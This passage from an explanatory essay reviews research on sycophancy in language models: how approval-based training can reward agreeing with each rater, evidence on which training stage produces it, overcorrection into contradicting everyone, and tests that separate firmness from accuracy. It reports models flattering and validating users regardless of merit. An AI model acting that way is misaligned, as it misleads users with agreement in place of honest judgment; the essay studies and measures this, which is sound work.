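Users' naive realism could make a model sycophantic if it is trained on their approval ratings. Suppose half the users who rate replies support a policy and half oppose it. Each gives 6 points to a reply that agrees with them, 5 to a balanced one and 4 to one that disagrees. A model that always supports the policy averages 5, and so does a balanced one, but a model that agrees with each rater averages 6. This can happen even if no rater wants flattery, as long as each finds the reply that agrees with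 them a little fairer or better.

Participants in the advice experiments showed this kind of preference. They rated the sycophantic replies about 9 percent higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic model more. In existing datasets of human preferences about advice, Cheng and Yu's team found that 38 percent of the preferred replies validated the user's feelings or perspective, compared with 33 percent of the rejected ones.

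Preference ratings may not be the main cause, though. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After training on sample conversations, the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. But larger models that had gone through preference training wrote many of the sample conversations, so human ratings may still have had an indirect effect.

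### Training a model to disagree

If developers penalize agreement, a model may learn to disagree instead of learning when to agree. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post *yes boss the ai that always agrees with you is not helping*, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalized a model for agreeing with users who were wrong, and it began to disagree with everything.

Instructions can overcorrect in the same way, as they did with GPT-4.1 in Christian and Mazor's disputes. When Cheng and Yu's team told models to be less validating, the models stopped validating anyone, even when validation was appropriate. Adding "when it is appropriate to do so" made the models apply the instruction to nearly every reply or to almost none.

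A model that contradicts everyone is no more independent than one that agrees with everyone, because its answer still depends on who is asking. It would tell both Ruth and Maya that they were wrong. But it would get a perfect score of 0 percent on the Reddit test, which counts only the pairs in which a model tells both sides they were not wrong.

A model with fixed priorities would also do well. Cheng and Yu's team trained models to favor particular values, and one trained to favor responsibility cleared both sides in only 23 percent of the pairs. This model was more consistent, but so would be one that always blamed the older person. On contested questions, training a model to stick to its answers could replace sycophancy with naive realism, especially if the model learns to explain disagreement as the user's mistake.

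### Firm or accurate?

When a question has a known answer, researchers can tell firmness from accuracy by checking which answers a model gives up. Two rates matter: how often the model drops a correct answer when the user objects, which Yang and colleagues call regressive yielding, and how often it drops a wrong answer for the right one, which they call progressive yielding.

| | Correct answers dropped (percent) | Wrong answers corrected (percent) |
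|---|---|---|
| Sycophant | 60 | 60 |
| Stubborn model | 5 | 5 |
| Accurate model | 5 | 60 |

The first column alone can't distinguish the stubborn model from the accurate one. Yang and colleagues focused on regressive yielding, which fell from 65.9 to 42.6 percent during the training of SmolLM3, one of the small models. The drop could mean that the model got better at recognizing bad objections, or that it became less responsive to objections in general.

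Even when a question is contested, researchers can check what makes a model change its answer. A bare "I disagree" gives the model almost no reason to change it, but a relevant new fact does. The fact should have about the same effect whichever side it helps.

Suppose both women mention that Maya had promised in writing to pay her half even if she couldn't come. A model that responds to evidence should shift toward Ruth's side in both conversations, while a sycophantic model would keep telling Maya she was right. In another pair of conversations, both women could mention that Ruth had agreed in writing to let Maya off paying. A model that sticks to its first answer would hardly change its judgment if it had already sided with Ruth. A model that passed both tests could still be wrong about who should pay, but neither sycophancy nor sticking to its first answer would explain its verdict.
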